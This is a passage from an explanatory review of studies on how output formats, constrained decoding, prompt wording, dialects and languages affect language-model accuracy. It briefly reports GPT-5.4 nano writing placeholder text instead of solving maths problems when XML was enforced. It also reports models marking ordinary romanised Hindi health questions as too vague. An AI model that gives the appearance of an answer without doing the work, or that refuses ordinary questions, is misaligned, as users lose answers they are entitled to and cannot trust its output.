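Only the experiments with misspelt training text compared variants within a language other than English.

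### Blocking tokens that break the schema

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability = old probability / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other token

Z is the sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens. Suppose a model has written {"city": "Sevilla", "population": and the schema requires a whole number next. With invented probabilities for three tokens:

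| Next token | Old probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
| unos (about) | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| 195 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 |

The constraint ensures that the model outputs a number and prevents it from writing "unos 685.000", which would have broken the format. But it also raises the probability of "195", the start of the province's figure of 1,950,000, from 15% to 25%, so the number may still be wrong.

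Schema-constrained decoding prevents code fences, greetings and translated field names, regardless of the prompt's tone or spelling. A reply can still be incomplete if it reaches the length limit, and programs differ in which schema features they enforce.

The constraint also does not guarantee the right language. A field that accepts any text allows both "gluten-free bread" and "pan sin gluten". Limiting the field to a fixed list of Spanish values would force the model to use Spanish. For free text, developers can instead fine-tune the model, as Chauhan and colleagues did.

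### Does asking for a format lower accuracy?

Requiring a structured output format often lowers accuracy in open models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 32B, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

| Open models | Valid format | Correct answers |
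|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | – | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for it and decoding enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format caused most of the loss, and enforcing the format added only 1.6 points to it. One likely cause is that the models showed less reasoning. The structured reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases.

The accuracy figures use lenient scoring, which counts correct answers even when the output format is invalid, so they don't reflect the main benefit of constrained decoding. A program that needs valid output would reject nearly half of the unconstrained replies. If valid and invalid replies were correct equally often, the strict score, which counts only valid replies, would be about 32% without constrained decoding and 51% with it.

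Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format or when software enforced JSON. But when the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano scored 59 points lower on the mathematics problems than with free-form answers. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Developers therefore need to test the model and format they plan to use.

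Asking for JSON would probably reduce accuracy less when a model looks up the population of Seville than when it solves a logic puzzle, because the lookup requires little reasoning.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Much of the lost accuracy returns if the model first answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format in a second call. When Lee and colleagues compared this method with a single call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. The two-call method uses about twice as many tokens. Turning on a model's own reasoning mode raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

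In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, re-examined whether enforcing a format does any harm by itself. They proved that it can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same:

new probability of the correct answer = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each token of the correct answer has its own Z. No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability. In the Seville example, the probability of the correct first token rose from 0.45 to 0.75.

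The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues gave credit for it. In their single-call tests, the constraint applied to the reasoning as well as the answer, and the proof gives no guarantee for that case. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and both find that the prompt causes most of the loss.

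Nguyen and colleagues asked six small Qwen models to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely, and then a larger model, Qwen3 32B, extracted the answer. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. For four of the six models, accuracy was 13 to 21 points lower than this when the reasoning and the answer went into a single constrained JSON object. Some of that difference may come from the larger model's help.

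For a question that needs reasoning, the safest approach is therefore to let the model reason without a required format and enforce the schema only on the final answer. Neither paper tested whether this works equally well when users write casually or in another language.

### Field names can change the values

Under constrained decoding, the software makes the model write each field name before its value, so the value depends partly on the name. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics. The models answered in a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed the name of the reasoning field from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

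| Model | "steps" | Long name enforced, prompt still says "steps" | Long name in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |

When the enforced name differed from the one in the prompt, five of the seven models improved and two got worse. When the names matched, six did better with the long name than with "steps". On harder mathematics problems, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

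Translating a field name from "city" to "ciudad" also changes the text before the value, so it could affect whether the model writes "Seville" or "Sevilla", and perhaps whether a fact is right. This is an inference, because Le didn't test translated names, and replacing one word with a whole instruction is a much bigger change than translating it. In the Arabic tool-call study by Kubrak and colleagues, translating the tool descriptions usually left accuracy the same or lowered it. A sensible default is to use the same field names for all users and make sure the prompt and the enforced schema agree.

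### Checking replies and trying again

A schema can't express every rule. For example, it may be unable to require that a reported total match the number of items in a list. Developers therefore often check the finished reply with a tool such as Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with a schema. If the check fails, they send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again.

Verma studied this method without constrained decoding. Rewording the system prompt had an uncertain effect, as did rewriting commands as statements in Mason's experiments.

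Retrying had a much clearer effect. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because of code fences, but 451 passed within three retries. The number of calls depends on how often a model fails. For a question that needed at least three calls, Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 3.04 and Haiku almost 8.

In the 24 cases that never passed, a field was too long, a problem the code fence had hidden at first. Removing the fence before checking would give the model a more useful error message, but Verma did not test whether that leads to fewer retries. Removing the fence alone made 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's fenced replies valid, compared with 45% of Haiku's.

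Sometimes failures come from overly strict limits in the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, and 18 of those failures occurred because a text was slightly over its length limit. Those 18 replies passed unchanged when the limits were raised.

Developers who write a schema with English in mind can easily cause such failures in other languages. A limit of 250 characters may be enough for an English summary but too short for the same summary in German. Verma's schema also restricted identifiers to lower-case a to z, digits and underscores, a rule that accepts "sevilla" but rejects "málaga" and any name in Hindi script. Constrained decoding would enforce this rule too, so the model could at best write "malaga". Developers can find such problems by checking each limit and pattern against real text in every language the service supports.

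### Making answers depend less on the prompt

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared five methods for reducing the effect of surface variation, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option labels in 52 tasks with fixed sets of answers, then measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts.

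| Method | Models with a significantly smaller gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher in all eight |
| Averaging the probabilities from several layouts | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | 1 of 8, with a larger gap in another | Much higher |

The fourth method penalises answers that change when random tokens in the prompt change. It ranked last on a measure of classification quality and needed several runs per question. The fifth method adds a penalty to fine-tuning when two layouts lead to different probabilities, and it performed worse than fine-tuning without the penalty.

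*Batch calibration* corrects a model's general preference for certain labels. Suppose a prompt leads the model to give "negative" an average probability of 70% over 100 product reviews. A review that gets only 60% for "negative" is less negative than average, so the method labels it "positive". This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Batch calibration might also help with romanised Hindi. In the health-service study by Khullar and colleagues, models were twice as likely to label an ordinary question as too vague when it was in Latin letters. A developer could calibrate romanised messages separately, though nobody has tested this. Batch calibration also assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the examples, its performance fell more than that of any other method. It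 would therefore be risky to use for identifying emergencies if they are rare.

Seleznyov and colleagues also found that picking the most probable option gave steadier results than letting the model write its answer. Hua and colleagues had found the opposite for Gemma 2 9B, which both studies tested. The findings probably differ because Hua and colleagues used a judge to score the written answers, while Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match.

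Training on varied phrasings can also improve a model's results on the worst phrasing of a task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks phrased in many ways, then tested them on new kinds of task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer. On the worst phrasing of each task, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.363 after this training and 0.210 after training on one phrasing per task. But several of the training methods lowered the worst-phrasing scores of Llama 3.1 8B.

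The simplest method, using only one phrasing in each training step, usually did as well as or better than two more complicated ones. When a step mixed phrasings, they pulled 57–64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40–57% of performance.

### Making an English prompt produce the answers of a German one

Some questions have several acceptable answers. When asked the nationality of a person with two citizenships, for example, a model may favour one in English and the other in German. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* tested ways of making Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts as it would answer German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones.

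The simplest was *persona prompting*, an instruction to answer from the perspective of people who speak the other language. Another was *activation steering*, which changes the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The researcher calculated the average difference between these numbers for answers typical of German prompts and answers typical of English ones. Adding that difference while the model processes an English prompt pushes it towards the German answers:

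new activation = old activation + strength × (average for German answers − average for English answers)

A third method was to train a small add-on to steer the model toward the other language's answers. The table shows how far apart the two sets of answers were, from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answers in common). It covers the set of test facts with the most consistent results.

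| English answers compared with | No change | Persona prompt | Steering | Trained add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

Persona prompting worked best in all three languages, but it closed only 12–24% of the gap, and the Spanish result was not statistically significant. Steering required a search over 48 model layers and 15 strengths, and it also worsened answers that had been fine before. In one Bulgarian test, it moved the model's answers about 182 ordinary facts further from the desired answers and moved only 36 closer.

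Persona prompting hardly affected answers about ordinary facts, but on questions about culture it raised the share of answers typical of the other language's culture from 33% to 86%. This is a drawback for a developer who only wants consistent facts.

The distances measure consistency, not correctness. The experiments also tested only one direction, from English towards another language. A Spanish speaker who wants a fact that the model recalls only in English would need the opposite direction, which remains untested.

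### Adding English when the model is unsure

One way to get such a fact is to show the model the question in both languages. Doing this for every question takes a lot of compute and can turn right answers into wrong ones, so *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) does it only when the model seems unreliable.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and software can read a provisional answer from each. Mitra and Agrawal chose the layers whose confidence best matched their accuracy and averaged their probabilities. The system switches to a bilingual prompt in either of two cases:

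- the model's final answer has a probability below a set threshold;
- the average of the chosen layers gives a different answer with high confidence.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions in nine languages. These are the results for reading comprehension:

| Languages and model | Original prompt | With fallback | Questions that triggered it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English, French, Spanish, Hindi* | | | | |
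| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.6% | 19.8% | 1.35× |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3% | 83.8% | 13.0% | 1.20× |
| *Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 73.2% | 37.8% | 1.62× |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.3% | 69.3% | 30.4% | 1.46× |
| *Urdu, Yorùbá* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 55.2% | 83.7% | 2.43× |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.0% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 2.14× |

Only the gain for Qwen3 4B in Urdu and Yorùbá was larger than the margin of error. That model did even better in those languages with English-only prompts, at 85.4%, so translating everything into English would have been simpler and more accurate for it.

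The results may be better than a real service could achieve, because the test already included an English version of every question. A real service would have to pay for translations, and some would contain errors.

Mitra and Agrawal also tried having the model reason first in the original language, then in English, and then choose between the results. In Urdu and Yorùbá, this raised accuracy to 69.7% for Llama and 83.6% for Qwen, at twice the cost of the original prompt. But Qwen's accuracy in Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili fell slightly, to 63.0%.

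The same rule could in principle send misspelt or romanised questions to a bilingual prompt. It would miss some, because models often stay confident when a change in wording or language makes them answer incorrectly.

### Training on misspelt text to handle dialects

In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested whether random misspellings can prepare a model for dialects it has rarely seen. They trained Llama 2 7B further on German, Italian and Arabic web pages. They left half of the pages unchanged, and in some words on the other pages they added, removed or replaced one letter or swapped it with its neighbour. For instance, "heute" (today) became "helte", while the South Tyrolean form is "heinte".

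They then trained a simple classifier to recognise what a user wants from the model's internal representation of a message. The classifier's training examples were all in standard German. The table shows accuracy with no extra training, with extra training on clean text, and with extra training on misspelt text:

| Variety | No extra training | Clean text | Misspelt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 94.2% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
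| Bavarian | 62.8% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| South Tyrolean | 67.6% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Swiss German | 53.0% | 51.9% | 60.0% |

The classifier classified the South Tyrolean "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" (set an alarm for 10 in the morning) as a restaurant booking before the extra training and as an alarm request afterwards.

In Swiss German, only training on misspelt text helped. In Bavarian, extra training on standard German explains over half of the gain. Misspellings added little in Arabic, where accuracy in identifying the topic of a dialect text rose from 73.9% to 76.8% after training on clean text and to 77.6% after training on misspelt text. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard language mainly in spelling, while the Arabic dialects also differ in vocabulary and grammar, which random letter changes can't reproduce.

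The method needs no dialect text and only one round of training, but it requires access to the model's parameters. The classifier took the model's internal state as input, so the experiments don't show whether the model would write more accurate replies or keep to a schema more often. For messages with ordinary typing errors, running a spelling checker first takes less computation and works with any model. In French, it recovered about half of the accuracy Qwen3 8B had lost.
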